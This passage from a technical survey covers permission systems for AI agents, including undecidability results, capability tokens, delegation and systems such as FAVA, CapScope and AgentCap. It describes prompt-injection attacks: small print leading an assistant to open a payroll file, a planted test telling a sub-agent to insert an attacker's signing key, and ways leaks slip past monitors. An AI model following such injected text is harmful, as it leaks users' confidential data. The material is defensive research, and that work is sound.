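Deciding whether this right can leak would therefore mean deciding whether the machine ever reaches its final state, and no algorithm can do that for every machine. The result also holds for some fixed sets of commands, so writing a special algorithm for each system does not always avoid the problem.

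The proof needs commands that create subjects, because they provide the endless tape. Without any creation, the matrix has a fixed size and a program could in principle try every configuration. The problem is then decidable but complete for polynomial space, which probably means that the time needed grows exponentially. Safety is also decidable if each command performs only one operation, but Harrison and colleagues consider such systems unrealistic. (Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, report an error in the 1976 proof about how hard this case is, and correct it.)

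The theorem doesn't rule out proving that a particular system is safe. Harrison and colleagues compare the theorem with a result about grammars for programming languages. No algorithm can decide for every grammar whether it is ambiguous, but people can still write a grammar and prove that it is unambiguous. Li and Tripunitara, in *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control*, call it a myth that safety is undecidable whenever owners can share access to their files. For another well-known scheme of this type, they give an algorithm whose running time grows with the cube of the input's size.

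### Deciding safety with types

*The Typed Access Matrix Model* (Sandhu, 1992) makes the question decidable by giving every subject and object a fixed type at creation and adding two restrictions. First, commands may only add rights, although the analysis can ignore a deletion if someone could grant the right again. Second, creation must not form a cycle of types, so if users can create assistants and assistants can create helpers, helpers must not be able to create users, assistants or other helpers.

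Applied to this example, Sandhu's method works as follows:

1. Put the creating commands in order, with parents before children.
2. Create one new assistant for each user, then one helper for each assistant, old or new.
3. Apply all the commands that pass on rights, again and again, until the matrix stops changing.
4. Look up the cell in question. If the right is absent, no sequence of commands could have put it there.

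One new helper per assistant is enough because a second helper would start in the same position and could gain only what the first could. Step 3 must end because the matrix now has a fixed size and commands only add rights.

The method can be slow. Sandhu proves that the problem is NP-hard even when nothing can be created, so there is probably no algorithm that is fast in every case. If each command involves at most three subjects or objects, such as a giver, a receiver and a file, the running time is polynomial in the size of the initial matrix. Sandhu thinks such commands are adequate for practical policies in which rights only accumulate.

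An agent that can start copies of itself violates the rule against circles. Sandhu states that the method extends to such loops if the child is no more powerful than its parent.

### What undecidability implies for agents

The 1976 undecidability theorem does not rule out checking an agent's grant if the grant stays the same for a whole session. No command can add rights, so the checker only has to compare the grant with a finite list of forbidden sets. The answer can still be wrong if a label is missing or a dangerous combination is not on the list.

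The theorem matters when agents can change what they or others may do, for example by starting sub-agents, writing tools or editing the file that contains their permissions. Even then, a designer can choose rules that make the answer easy to prove. Eisenach and colleagues did this in L3M by keeping each new agent's grant within its parent's.

A matrix can also be safe for a right without keeping information private. Harrison and colleagues model who has access to which objects, not what the objects contain. If the invoice assistant copies the payroll into a notes file that the whole office can read, no one has gained a right, but the office can now read the payroll. A checker has to track where data is copied to detect this.

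### Paths from a label to an outlet

*FAVA* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks whether labelled data can reach a forbidden destination. A language model reads the task and any records of earlier calls, then extracts the data to protect, the planned actions, the conditions on them and the possible destinations. An ordinary program turns these into a permission graph, with nodes for data sources, tool calls and destinations. An edge can show that one node's output feeds into another, or that one action must wait for a condition.

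In the invoice example, the invoices might be labelled "confidential". The graph might have an edge from them to the step that adds up the amounts, and another from that step to the email to Alice. Labels travel along the edges, so the email also counts as confidential. If the policy forbids sending confidential data by email, the system blocks the message.

To find such paths, the system gives an SMT solver two kinds of true-or-false variable. $H[v, \ell]$ means that node $v$ has the label $\ell$, and $A[v, c]$ means that $v$ has permission $c$, such as permission to use the network. For a policy that forbids data with label $\ell$ from using $c$, the solver must satisfy the following for every node:

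$$\lnot \bigl( H[v, \ell] \land A[v, c] \bigr)$$

The solver must also give the proposed call every permission the call requires. If the solver cannot satisfy all the conditions, a second search identifies the path that caused the conflict. Before each call that has an effect, the system adds whatever has happened since the last check and runs the check again.

A trusted function can remove a label only if the policy names the function and specifies what it removes. A model can't remove a label by describing some text as a "summary". For example, the firm could declare that it trusts the function that adds up the invoices, and the total could then go to Alice but the invoices could not. This is the exception for totals from the earlier table, applied to the data in a particular call rather than to everything the grant allows.

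When the solver finds no forbidden path, the formal policy would allow the call. The system still blocks it if the model's reading of the task suggests that the action is sensitive, dangerous or ambiguous.

### Results for FAVA

Zhang and colleagues tested the system on 801 cases from three benchmarks. It made the right decision in 90.5% of them, blocking 98.9% of violations and allowing 57.7% of legitimate cases. The results varied greatly between sets of cases:

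| Cases | Violations blocked | Legitimate cases allowed |
|---|---|---|
| OctoBench (instructions for coding projects) | 196 of 201 | 1 of 16 |
| OpenAgentSafety (agent safety tasks) | 301 of 303 | 2 of 56 |
| ActPlane (public tests, including file flows) | 20 of 20 | 15 of 15 |
| ActPlane (recorded sequences of actions) | 114 of 114 | 76 of 76 |

On the first two sets, FAVA blocked nearly everything. A program that refused every request would have made 504 correct decisions out of 576, compared with FAVA's 500. On OpenAgentSafety, a simple guard that searched for suspicious text refused every request and scored 84.4%, the same as FAVA. Most cases in these sets are violations, so the overall score is a poor measure of whether people could get their work done with the system.

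The perfect score on the recorded sequences also doesn't show whether the system can follow a path through the graph. The benchmark supplied evidence about each sequence, and the system attached it directly to the nodes where the violations occurred. When Zhang and colleagues removed the edges that carry data through the graph, the score stayed at 100%. The same change reduced the score on the 35 public ActPlane cases from 100% to 42.9%, which is better evidence that the paths matter, though the sample is small.

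The solver's median time was under a millisecond, but 521 of the 607 graphs in the timing test had only one or two nodes, so most checks did not involve long chains of calls. The initial reading of a task took much longer, averaging 18.9 seconds in one test.

Zhang and colleagues state that the formal guarantee covers only the graph, not the task description or the agent's full behaviour. If the model misses a label or an edge, the solver may allow a forbidden call. In one case, the model missed a project's requirements about tests and exports, and the system allowed an action that it should have blocked. More often, the system blocked actions it should have allowed, with 69 such cases and 7 missed violations. For example, it blocked an apology that quoted an offensive remark because it treated the quotation as new abuse.

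The prototype also represents a shell command as a single destination, so the graph doesn't show which files the command opened or which servers it contacted. Those details determine whether the command is harmful.

### Limits on use

A set of permitted requests cannot express the narrow invoice grant's limit of one message, because an identical second message is the same request as the first. Such limits need counters, which can make permissions behave in surprising ways.

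Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, present a policy language with such limits. In their main example, an agent may delete two objects, A and B, once each. It has two permissions, in this order:

1. Delete B, once.
2. Delete A, once.

For each call, the system uses the first permission that covers the call and has not run out. Now suppose someone widens the first permission to cover either object. It would be natural to expect the agent to be able to do everything it could do before, and perhaps more. In fact, it gains one sequence and loses another:

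| Sequence | Original permissions | After widening |
|---|---|---|
| B, then A | allowed | allowed |
| A, then B | allowed | blocked at B |
| A, then A | blocked at the second A | allowed |

After the change, deleting A uses up the first permission. The second permission covers only A, so the agent can delete A again but can no longer delete B. A comparison of single requests, like the one Cedar's tools make, would find no difference, because each version lets the agent delete either object first.

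A better way of choosing permissions would not solve the problem in general. Suppose one permission lets the agent delete A or B, another lets it delete A or C, and each works once. If the agent deletes A first, the system has to use one of them. Using the first prevents the agent from deleting B later, and using the second prevents it from deleting C. The system cannot know which deletion the agent will need. Shivakumar and colleagues take this argument from Barth and Mitchell's earlier work on licences for digital media. It assumes that the system must decide at once and cannot later reassign a deletion to the other permission.

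### Checking a revision

Agenra can certify that a revised policy still allows every sequence of calls that the old one did, given the same results from the tools. If $S_{old}$ and $S_{new}$ are the sets of sequences allowed by the two versions, the property is

$$S_{old} \subseteq S_{new}$$

Some revisions, by their form alone, preserve every sequence of calls that the old policy allowed. Examples are raising a limit, adding a permission to the end of the list, and swapping two permissions that can never cover the same call. For other revisions, a program proposes how to match the old policy's counters with the new policy's. A checker written in Lean then verifies that whenever the old policy allows a call, the new one does too, and that the counters still match afterwards. If both conditions hold for every possible call, the new policy also allows every sequence of calls that the old one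 did, whatever its length.

Shivakumar and colleagues tested these checks on 51 revisions that they wrote themselves, including all 24 orders of a policy with four permissions. Agenra certified all 21 revisions that preserved every old sequence, 16 from their form and 5 by matching counters. It certified none of the other 30, and replaying the calls confirmed that each blocked something that used to work. Shivakumar and colleagues caution that the 51 revisions do not represent ordinary maintenance, and that the checks may fail to certify some harmless revisions.

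They also tried a real change from Dyad, an open-source tool for building apps, which had raised its limit on free agent messages from five to ten. Agenra certified the change, but its model differed from the real system. Dyad restores the allowance when a message fails, whereas Agenra deducts each call before it runs and never restores it. Under that rule, the invoice assistant could lose its only message to a mail server error and be unable to try again.

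### Why preserving workflows is not safety

The condition $S_{old} \subseteq S_{new}$ ensures that a revision takes nothing away, but it doesn't limit what the revision adds, so it can't catch overbroad grants. For example, adding a second permission to delete A preserves every old sequence and also lets the agent delete A twice. A policy that allowed everything would also meet the condition.

Shivakumar and colleagues show the same thing with a task much like the invoice one, in which an agent sends the public part of a private report to someone called Alice. The agent may look up her address once and send one message. Raising the limit on lookups to two lets the agent confirm the address, which is useful and harmless. Raising the limit on messages to two lets it send a second message, which the task forbids. Agenra certifies that both changes preserve every workflow, so a separate safety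 rule is needed to distinguish them.

One such rule is a ceiling with its own counters. In Agenra, both the user's list and the application's list must permit every call. If someone raises the message limit in the user's list but not in the application's, the agent can still send only one message. This protection disappears if the same person changes both lists, as happens in the experiment.

Agenra can also search for forbidden sequences directly. Someone describes the possible calls, their results and what counts as a violation, and the program tries every sequence up to a given length. In the report task, it found no violation with a limit of one message, but found the second message with a limit of two. The search grows quickly with sequence length. Increasing the maximum from six events to eight raised the number of states from 66,575 to more than 12 million, and the search time from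 about 0.8 seconds to 154 seconds.

The search also depends on a complete description of the task. The original policy allowed the agent to send Alice any public text, including text unrelated to the report. Shivakumar and colleagues added a rule that the message must come from the function that selects the report's public fields. The agent could still give that function some other document and send the result, so they needed another rule that the function's input must come from the report.

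## Comparison with capability-based access control

Capability systems distribute permissions as tokens that programs hold and pass to each other, such as the file handles in TACIT and the tokens in L3M. This makes combinations of rights harder to check than when one program can read every agent's permissions. Capabilities prevent a mistake that lists and policies allow. They also make it simple to check that a sub-agent gets no more access than its parent, but they don't make it easier to tell whether the first agent got too much.

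### Access lists and capabilities

An operating system can store Anderson's access matrix by column, giving each file an access list of who may use it, or by row, giving each program a list of what it may use. Each entry in a program's list is a capability. Dennis and Van Horn designed a system that stores rows in *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations* (1966).

A capability names an object and carries the rights its holder has over that object. *Capability- and Object-Based System Concepts*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a program that adds a record to a file with the call `PUT(file-capability, "this is a record")`. The capability identifies the file and shows that the program may write to it. In Dennis and Van Horn's design, a process could create a subordinate process and give it its own list of capabilities. According to *Early Capability Architectures*, the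 operation `GRANT` copied a capability into that list with the access rights the parent specified, and `UNGRANT` deleted it.

The object-capability model applies the same idea inside a programming language. A capability is a reference to an object, and code can affect the outside world only by calling objects it has references to. Code can get a reference by creating the object, by starting out with the reference, or by receiving it from other code that has it, but not by writing down the object's name. If the invoice assistant has no reference to the payroll and cannot get one from anything it can reach, it cannot open the payroll, whatever text it reads.

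With an access list or a central policy such as Cedar's, the caller presents an identity and names a resource, and the system looks up whether to allow the request. *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft by Bucci, Caballero and colleagues for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, describes this as asking "Who are you?" A capability system instead requires proof that the request is authorized.

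### The confused deputy

The NCSC's description of language models as confusable deputies goes back to *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Users could run a Fortran compiler and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also wrote usage statistics to a file in its own directory, so the operating system let it write to any file there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. When a user named the billing file for the debugging output, the compiler overwrote the billing information.

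The user had no right to change the billing file, and the compiler did not need to change it. But the compiler ran with both the user's rights and its own, and its request to open a file did not specify which rights to use. With capabilities, the user would have had to pass the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and she had none for the billing file. The compiler would have used a separate capability for its statistics.

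The invoice assistant is in the same position as the compiler if `read_file` takes a path and runs with the user's rights. A supplier who can't open `payroll.csv` can put its path in the small print of an invoice, and the assistant may then open the file. If the assistant instead holds only twelve handles, one for each invoice, it can't use that path to open the payroll file.

How well capability-based access control works depends on how much each capability covers. Bucci and colleagues point out that a capability for several resources brings the problem back, because the holder has to name the resource separately. For example, a handle on a whole drive requires the holder to supply a path. They recommend that the holder first derive a capability for the one resource it needs, then use that one. This is good advice for a compiler, but it helps less when a model chooses the resource, because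 text it has just read, such as the small print in a document, may influence its choice.

Capabilities are also less effective for a language model than for Hardy's compiler. The compiler is a fixed program, so a programmer can make sure that it uses the user's capability for debugging output and its own for statistics. A language model chooses which handle to use at each step. If a task involves both the invoices and the payroll, the assistant holds handles for both, and injected text can cause it to send the wrong one. Capabilities remove the confusion that comes from names, but they help with the model's choice among its own handles only by keeping the number of handles small.

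Tallam (2026) makes a stronger claim in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*. An agent's authority is the intersection of the capability sets along its chain of delegation, from the person who gave the task to the agent that makes the call. Tallam argues that this rules out the confused deputy, because a deputy can never have more authority than its caller. For Hardy's compiler, the intersection would protect the bills, but it would also stop the compiler from writing its statistics, since users had no right to write to that file either. For an agent, the intersection doesn't stop the usual attack. The supplier who wrote the small print is not in the chain, so the supplier's lack of rights doesn't limit the agent's authority, and the agent may still be able to open the payroll if the user can.

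### Typed permissions and capabilities

Habitat Chronicles (2017), a blog by practitioners, warns readers not to let the word "capabilities" mislead them and advises them to look at the underlying ideas. Discussions of agents often run two of these ideas together. A permission is typed if it declares what kinds of action, resource and argument it covers. It is a capability if possessing it is what allows the action. All four combinations exist:

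| | Capability | Not a capability |
|---|---|---|
| **Typed** | A file handle in TACIT | A Cedar policy that lets the assistant email Alice |
| **Untyped** | A random string that opens a shared folder | A list of allowed shell patterns |

The Cedar policy is typed because a validator can check it against a schema. But the assistant doesn't hold the policy and can't pass it on, and a copy of it would give another agent no access.

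Bucci and colleagues call the random string an opaque token. Anyone who has it can use it, as with a link to a shared folder, and the service looks up what it allows in a table. Someone who has only the string cannot tell whether it opens 12 files or 400, so a static checker can't compare the token's permissions with a ceiling unless the service provides the table.

Types matter more than possession for finding overbroad grants. A checker can use a permission's declared action and scope to determine which requests it allows, whereas possession determines who can use the permission.

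### Delegation, revocation and audit

Suppose a bookkeeper can read the invoices because their owner put her on an access list, and she wants an agent to read them for her. She has to ask the owner to add the agent. If the owner is away, she may give the agent her password, which lets it do everything she can. Bucci and colleagues call this impersonation, because she can't revoke the agent's access without changing her own, and the log can't show which of them opened a file. If she had a capability for the invoices instead, she could make a more limited copy of it for the agent herself.

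They also argue against forbidding an agent to pass on its rights. An agent that may not delegate can still carry out requests for another agent, and the log will then show only the agent that carried them out. AgentCap and DelegateGuard, two systems for controlling agents, nevertheless limit how many times an agent's rights may be passed on. The limit keeps delegation chains short enough to verify, but two agents that can exchange messages can get around it.

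Revocation is simpler with an access list, where the owner deletes an entry, than with capabilities, where the owner may not know who has copies. A programmer can make a capability revocable by handing out a reference to a small forwarding object instead of the file itself, and later switching the forwarder off. Everyone who received the reference loses access at once, even those who got it from someone else. Earlier analyses had concluded that capability systems could not revoke access, but Miller and Shapiro argue in *Paradigm Regained* that those analyses considered only who had access to which object and ignored what the objects do. For signed tokens, the service has to keep a list of revoked ones, which it can shorten if every token has an expiry date.

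Revocation is also difficult with access lists, because they don't record who requested a grant. If the owner adds the agent at the bookkeeper's request, the log records the owner's change but not the bookkeeper's request. When the bookkeeper leaves the firm, deleting her entry leaves the agent's entry in place. A chain of delegations would connect the two entries. It would also show whom to hold responsible for misuse, though Bucci and colleagues note that an agent that exists for a few seconds can't be held responsible, so the chain has to lead back to a person or a company.

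Another concern is that language models may not be able to keep secrets, and every capability on a network depends on a secret token. An attacker could inject an instruction telling a model to reveal its tokens. Designers can reduce this risk by storing tokens where the model cannot read them, or by tying each token to one agent and one session.

### Examining all rights together

The combined effect of all permissions is clearly easier to check when they are in a central policy. A solver can check a whole set of Cedar policies because it is given the whole set. In a fully distributed capability system, nobody has a complete list of permissions. One agent might hold a token for the payroll and receive a token for an outside channel from another agent, and no program would have the information needed to detect the combination.

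If one program issues all the tokens, some of this advantage returns. *AgentCap* describes a policy engine that issues every original token and an analyzer that checks the engine's policy before deployment. For a customer-service policy with eight permissions, the analyzer classified all 28 pairs and found that the policy prohibits six. It also found that no agent could obtain the permission to delete a customer, because the policy's rule on prerequisite permissions conflicted with its rule on prohibited combinations. This error made the grant too narrow. The analyzer could find it without knowing any task because the policy contradicted itself, whereas a policy that is only too broad contains no such contradiction.

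### What attenuation guarantees

When one agent starts another, L3M applies attenuation, which requires the new agent's grant to stay within its parent's. If $G_0$ is the first grant and $G_1, \dots, G_n$ are the grants further down the chain, then $G_{i+1} \subseteq G_i$ for every $i$, so $G_n \subseteq G_0$ however long the chain is. An attacker who takes over any sub-agent can do at most what the first grant allowed. If the first grant stays within a yardstick $Y$, so does every grant below it, and those grants need no separate check against $Y$.

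As in L3M, an attenuation check has nothing to compare the first grant, $G_0$, with. Widening $G_0$ can't make the check fail, because any later grant $G_1 \subseteq G_0$ is also a subset of the larger set. Widening $G_0$ can only make the check accept requests it used to reject, so the broader the first grant is, the fewer errors the check will report.

*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect. In its system, a grant records who holds it, its purpose, the labels of the data it covers, the permitted operations and destinations, how many more times the holder may delegate, and whether someone has revoked it. When one agent delegates to another, the new grant may not exceed the original in any of these respects. For example, if an agent that summarises a confidential contract hands the formatting to a helper, the helper gets only the operations it needs and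 one destination, the reply to the user. If a hidden clause in the contract tells the helper to send the text to an outside address, a monitor blocks the request.

The test had 45 attacks, divided equally among sending data outside, giving a child agent more authority than its parent, and continuing to act after revocation. With a narrow first grant, none succeeded, because every attack required something the grant ruled out. Tran-Truong and colleagues therefore treat this result only as a check that the program follows its specification. When they added a single outside address to the first grant "for convenience", 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded. The monitor still blocked the attacks that came after a revocation, but those that gave a child access to the outside address passed the attenuation check, because the parent had that access too.

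The wider grant blocked none of the 45 legitimate actions in the test, so no user would have had a reason to complain. Three other excesses (extra data labels, an unnecessary operation and permission to delegate further) did not change the results. The attacks were not designed to exploit them, so they may still be dangerous.

### A permitted outlet that outsiders can read

Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that even a narrow first grant allows some leaks if it permits a destination that outsiders can read and the monitor ignores the content and quantity of what the agent sends. The monitor in their proof checks the actor, purpose, operation, data labels, destination, and chain of delegations.

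1. The monitor permits at least one harmless message to that destination.
2. Another message could match it in every respect that the monitor considers, but contain a secret.
3. The monitor receives the same inputs for both messages, so it makes the same decision.
4. It therefore permits the message with the secret, and an outsider can read it.

This proof has the same form as the argument that a checker cannot judge what a task needs unless someone writes it down. Its second step requires that harmless text and secret text sometimes have the same label, since otherwise the monitor could distinguish them. This happens in one of the five workflows that Tran-Truong and colleagues tested, where an agent reviews code with an unpublished security flaw and posts a comment that outsiders can see. A legitimate comment is based on the same confidential data as a leak, so it has the same label. The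 monitor relies on what the agent declares, so an attacker can also get the agent to declare no label.

In a test with conversations between agents, data leaked in 38 of 45 attacked runs without the monitor and in 9 with it. Those nine were all of the attacked runs in the code review workflow. The monitor stopped every leak in the other four workflows.

In a similar experiment, a monitor that searched outgoing messages for the secret data stopped all the leaks, but it blocked so many legitimate messages that the agents completed only 20% of their tasks. Tran-Truong and colleagues conclude that such outlets need rules about content in addition to capabilities. A type can sometimes provide a rule like this. For example, `sendTotalToAlice` accepts only a number, so the invoice assistant could leak very little through it, whereas a permission to email Alice any text has the weakness described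 in the proof.

### CapScope

Attenuation cannot correct the first grant, so that grant has to be narrow from the start. Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, built CapScope to narrow the first grant for coding agents. Each permission is a pair, $\mathrm{Cap}[e, \varphi]$. The effect $e$ is reading, writing or running a command, and the scope $\varphi$ is a condition on the arguments, such as requiring a path to be inside `src`. As with refinement types, one permission stays within another if both have the same effect and the first permission's scope implies the second's.

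CapScope avoids some of the problems with text patterns. It works out where a path leads before comparing it, so `invoices/november/../../payroll.csv` is treated as `payroll.csv`. It also splits a compound command into parts and checks each one, so permission to run the test tool `pytest` does not extend to `pytest; rm -r src`.

A session runs as follows:

1. Before any agent reads a file, a separate model call receives the user's request and the names of the project's files, and predicts which permissions the whole task will need.
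2. Ordinary code checks the prediction, turns it into a ceiling and freezes it.
3. When the main agent delegates a subtask, it proposes permissions for the sub-agent. Ordinary code adds any that the sub-agent's role requires, discards whatever exceeds the ceiling, and stores the rest in a table for that sub-agent.
4. Before each tool call, the harness checks the table of the agent that made the call.

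The separate tables matter most. Suppose a user asks for a fix to a login module, and the main agent assigns one sub-agent to run the tests and another to edit the code. An attacker has planted a test that prints an official-looking notice saying that the signing key has changed and that the new one, which is actually the attacker's, must be put in `src/auth/keys.py`. A list of banned files is unlikely to include that path, and a single policy for the task has to allow edits in `src`. Under CapScope, the agent that runs the tests has no permission to write, so the attack fails even if the model treats the notice as genuine. The attack could still succeed if the agent that edits the code read the same notice and had permission to write anywhere in `src`.

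Bouras and colleagues tested five small Python repairs, with the injected instruction in five different places and three runs of each combination. All four conditions used the same team of agents and the same model, Qwen 3.5 Flash:

| Permissions | Injected action took effect | Repairs completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| Fixed list of banned paths and commands | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
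| One policy per task, shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The banned list was nearly useless because the injected actions were ordinary ones, such as running one of the project's scripts. With CapScope, the model still attempted the injected action in 34 of the 75 runs, so greater resistance to injection does not explain the drop from 33 to 3. The drop is good evidence for giving each agent its own permissions.

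All three successful attacks came through `AGENTS.md`, a file of project instructions that the harness loads automatically. Bouras and colleagues describe two ways an attack can still succeed. A sub-agent may get more permissions than its subtask needs, such as write access to a whole directory when it has to change one file. Or the injected text may influence how the main agent describes a subtask, so that the sub-agent receives the permission the attacker wants. The upper limit on permissions comes from trusted text, but the main agent divides up the permissions within that limit after it has started reading the project.

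Two of the seven repairs that failed did so because the predicted ceiling left out a permission they needed. In two others, the agent that ran the tests proposed the right edit, but nobody passed it to the agent that could apply it. The last three passed their tests but ran out of time. CapScope was slow partly because nobody was there to stop an agent from retrying. In 27 of the 34 runs with an attempted attack, the agent tried more than once.

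The experiment covers only one model and five simple bugs, and Bouras and colleagues list several gaps in the protection. They did not test injected instructions in file names, which are part of the model's input when it predicts the ceiling. Commands such as `grep` can read files outside an agent's reading scope. CapScope also removes redirections before it checks a command, so an agent with no permission to write could apparently send a permitted command's output into a source file. Bouras and colleagues rely on a sandbox to prevent this.

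The CapScope paper describes the system as a reference monitor "rather than an object-capability system", because the model still names files with strings and the harness looks up each request in a table. By the distinction made earlier, CapScope's permissions are typed but are not capabilities. A policy language could presumably do much the same if it treated each sub-agent as a separate user.

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) also combines typed permissions with a ceiling for each task. Both must allow a call, so a broad permission can't exceed a narrow ceiling, and a broad ceiling doesn't create any permissions. The ceiling format shows how easily a correctly typed ceiling can allow too much. In the current version, an empty effects list forbids all effects, but omitting the list imposes no restriction. In the older version, an empty list also meant no restriction, and the system still interprets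 old records that way. A type checker would accept the empty list in either version.

### AgentCap

AgentCap is closer to a true capability system because it issues signed tokens. Each token allows one action on one resource for a limited time and number of calls, and only a particular agent in a particular session can use it. In the banking policy, for example, a token to send money lasts 30 seconds and allows one payment. The agent must first have permission to check the balance, and the engine refuses a recipient who appears only in untrusted text. The agent must also declare a purpose from a fixed list, but this is a weak safeguard because the model choosing the purpose may have been fooled.

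When an agent delegates a token, the action $a$ and resource $r$ stay the same. The number of calls $b$ and the expiry time $e$ may not increase, and the number of further delegations $d$ must fall:

$$a' = a, \quad r' = r, \quad b' \le b, \quad e' \le e, \quad d' < d$$

A parent with a token for the whole drive therefore can't give its child a token for only the November folder. It can only pass on access to the whole drive for a shorter time or fewer calls. These conditions apply to each child separately. A parent limited to one call can give two children one call each, so the children can make two calls in total unless the gateway also counts their calls against the parent's limit.

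Five controlled scenarios tested the parts of AgentCap's design. In one, the engine issued only the four permissions a task needed instead of all eight, and every legitimate action still worked. In another, it blocked three malicious calls, while a simpler system that limited only time and number of calls let eight calls through before the allowance ran out. Two scenarios tested delegation, and AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to expand a token or use it in an unrelated session. In the fifth, it blocked both prohibited combinations of permissions.

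The end-to-end tests used AgentDojo and InjecAgent, another set of tasks with injected instructions:

| Model and benchmark | Successful attacks, without and with AgentCap | Tasks completed under attack, without and with AgentCap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, AgentDojo | 45.6%, 5.1% | 73.6%, 74.9% |
| GPT-5.4, AgentDojo | 33.2%, 0.0% | 75.7%, 75.0% |
| GPT-4o, InjecAgent | 23.2%, 8.6% | 74.1%, 62.2% |
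| GPT-5.4, InjecAgent | 12.0%, 0.0% | 73.0%, 65.4% |

These are large reductions, although each figure comes from a single run. Some of the remaining attacks only tried to change what the agent said, which no check on tool calls can prevent. The others got through because the policy left an argument unprotected or did not mark a field as untrusted.

AgentCap also did better than Progent on AgentDojo, but the comparison is uneven because a model wrote Progent's policies during each task, while AgentCap's were written beforehand from the tools' schemas and the benchmark's task descriptions. A firm that knows its tasks in advance could write policies this way, but most users of a general assistant couldn't.

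The results also don't show how much the tokens contributed. In these tests, the policy engine issued a token when a call met its conditions, and the gateway checked the token before running the call. For a single agent, that is nearly the same as checking a policy before each call. The rule about untrusted recipients probably accounts for much of the effect. Tokens should matter more when agents delegate to each other, but only the small scenarios tested delegation.

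AgentCap can revoke permissions automatically. Every refused call lowers an agent's trust score, and under the default settings an agent loses its write permission after two anomalies and is sandboxed after three. This contains a hijacked agent, but it also lets an attacker who can provoke three refused calls stop a legitimate agent from finishing its work.

### Delegation in a central policy

A central policy can provide similar limits without tokens. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, start with policies that derive rights from stored relationships, such as "the bookkeeper is a viewer of this folder". Their method adds agents, delegations and sessions to such a policy and leaves the rules for people unchanged. For a right $r$ over a resource $o$, the agents with access are

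$$\mathrm{Agents}(r, o) = \mathrm{Delegated}(r, o) \cap \mathrm{InScope}(o)$$

The first set contains every agent to which a person with that right has delegated, directly or through other agents. The second contains every agent with an active session in the part of the organisation that the resource belongs to. If the bookkeeper delegates to an assistant for an hour, the assistant can read the invoices only during that hour, while it has an active session in the part of the organisation that the invoices belong to and she can read them herself.

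Ibrahim and Li prove that whenever the system gives an agent access, some person has the same right and an unbroken chain of valid delegations leads from that person to the agent. People's own rights, which the firm has already recorded, therefore limit what an agent can access, but that limit is usually high. It would catch an agent that reads files its user can't read, but not the 388 unnecessary files in the broad invoice grant if the user can read the whole drive.

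Because the delegations are all in one graph, the firm can look up which agents can currently read the payroll, which would be hard with distributed tokens. Removing one delegation also cuts off every agent that depended on it. The added delay is modest. With about 786,000 stored relationships, the median check took just under 7 milliseconds. The mean time was 2.2 times as high as with the original policy because a few checks were much slower.

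The limit on sub-agents is looser than attenuation. A sub-agent's access depends on the scope of its own session, so a sub-agent with a wider scope than its parent may reach files that the parent can't. Ibrahim and Li leave the definition of a narrower scope to the policy's designer.

The definitions also seem to allow a confused deputy. Suppose the bookkeeper and the payroll manager both delegate to one shared assistant, which has a session in a scope that covers both their files. The bookkeeper, who isn't allowed to see the payroll, asks the assistant to open it. The system finds a valid delegation from the payroll manager and an active session, so it allows the request. In the published schema, a session records which agent is acting but not whom it is working for. Like Hardy's compiler, the assistant has rights from two people, and its request doesn't show whose rights it is using. A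 separate agent for each user would avoid the problem.

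## Permissions that depend on context

The shared assistant in the delegation example should open the payroll for the payroll manager but not for the bookkeeper, although both requests lead to the same call. Many permissions likewise depend on the situation in which a call is made. A checker can take the situation into account only if someone supplies the relevant facts, and some facts are much easier to supply than others.

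### Five kinds of context

Each row of this table changes the invoice task so that the answer depends on a different kind of fact:

| Context | Version of the invoice task | Can a permission express it? | Static checks that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The call's arguments | Write to Alice and nobody else | Yes, given a schema | All the comparisons in Cedar's tools |
| Time and environment | Send the total only during office hours | Yes, as a condition on the clock | The same, with the time as one more unknown |
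| Earlier calls | Send the total only after the bookkeeper approves it | Yes, if something records the calls | Proofs about sequences, in languages built for them |
| Origin and recipient of data | Send Alice figures from the invoices but never from the payroll | Yes, if labels follow the data | Proofs about labels, as far as the labels are right |
| Purpose or social norm | Send Alice the invoices for the accounts, but not to help her other clients win business | Only through a written substitute | Checks of the substitute |

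The checker can read the arguments from the call and the time from the gateway's clock. It needs a log to check earlier calls, and it needs labels and a way to track copies to check where data came from. No part of the system observes the purpose of a call, and a purpose that the model declares, as in AgentCap, may be wrong.

A static check can ignore context by considering every situation at once. Let $G_c$ be the set of requests that a grant allows in context $c$. If

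$$\bigcup_c G_c \subseteq Y$$

then the grant stays within the yardstick in every situation. This check never misses an excess, provided the list of contexts is complete, but it can raise false alarms about situations that cannot happen. It also can't detect a permission that is too broad only at certain times, unless the yardstick mentions time too. If the firm's ceiling allows mail to Alice, a permission to write to her at three in the morning will pass.

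### Dogwood

Amazon's Dogwood, released in 2026, extends Cedar with conditions on earlier calls. AWS's *Temporal policies* explains that every Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy, and that the new conditions go in a block marked `when temporal`. AgentCore keeps a history of each session and checks it whenever the agent makes a call.

The history consists of events. According to AWS's *Authoring temporal policies*, an authorized call produces a `request` event, a successful result produces a `response` event, and a refusal or failure produces an `error` event. A condition can match an event by its action, its inputs and, for a response, its outputs.

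Suppose the firm adds a tool called `approve_message`, which shows the bookkeeper a proposed email and returns her answer. This policy, adapted from an AWS example about selling shares, lets the assistant send only what she has approved:

```
permit (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"send_email",
  resource
) when temporal {
  formerly within 1h
    AgentCore::Action::"approve_message"::response{
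      eventResource: resource,
      input.recipient: context.input.recipient,
      input.text: context.input.text,
      output.approved: true
    }
};
```

Inside the braces, the names on the left refer to the earlier event, and `context.input` refers to the call that the gateway is deciding now. A session might go as follows:

1. The assistant adds up the invoices and calls `approve_message` with Alice's address and a sentence stating the total. The bookkeeper agrees, and AgentCore records a response.
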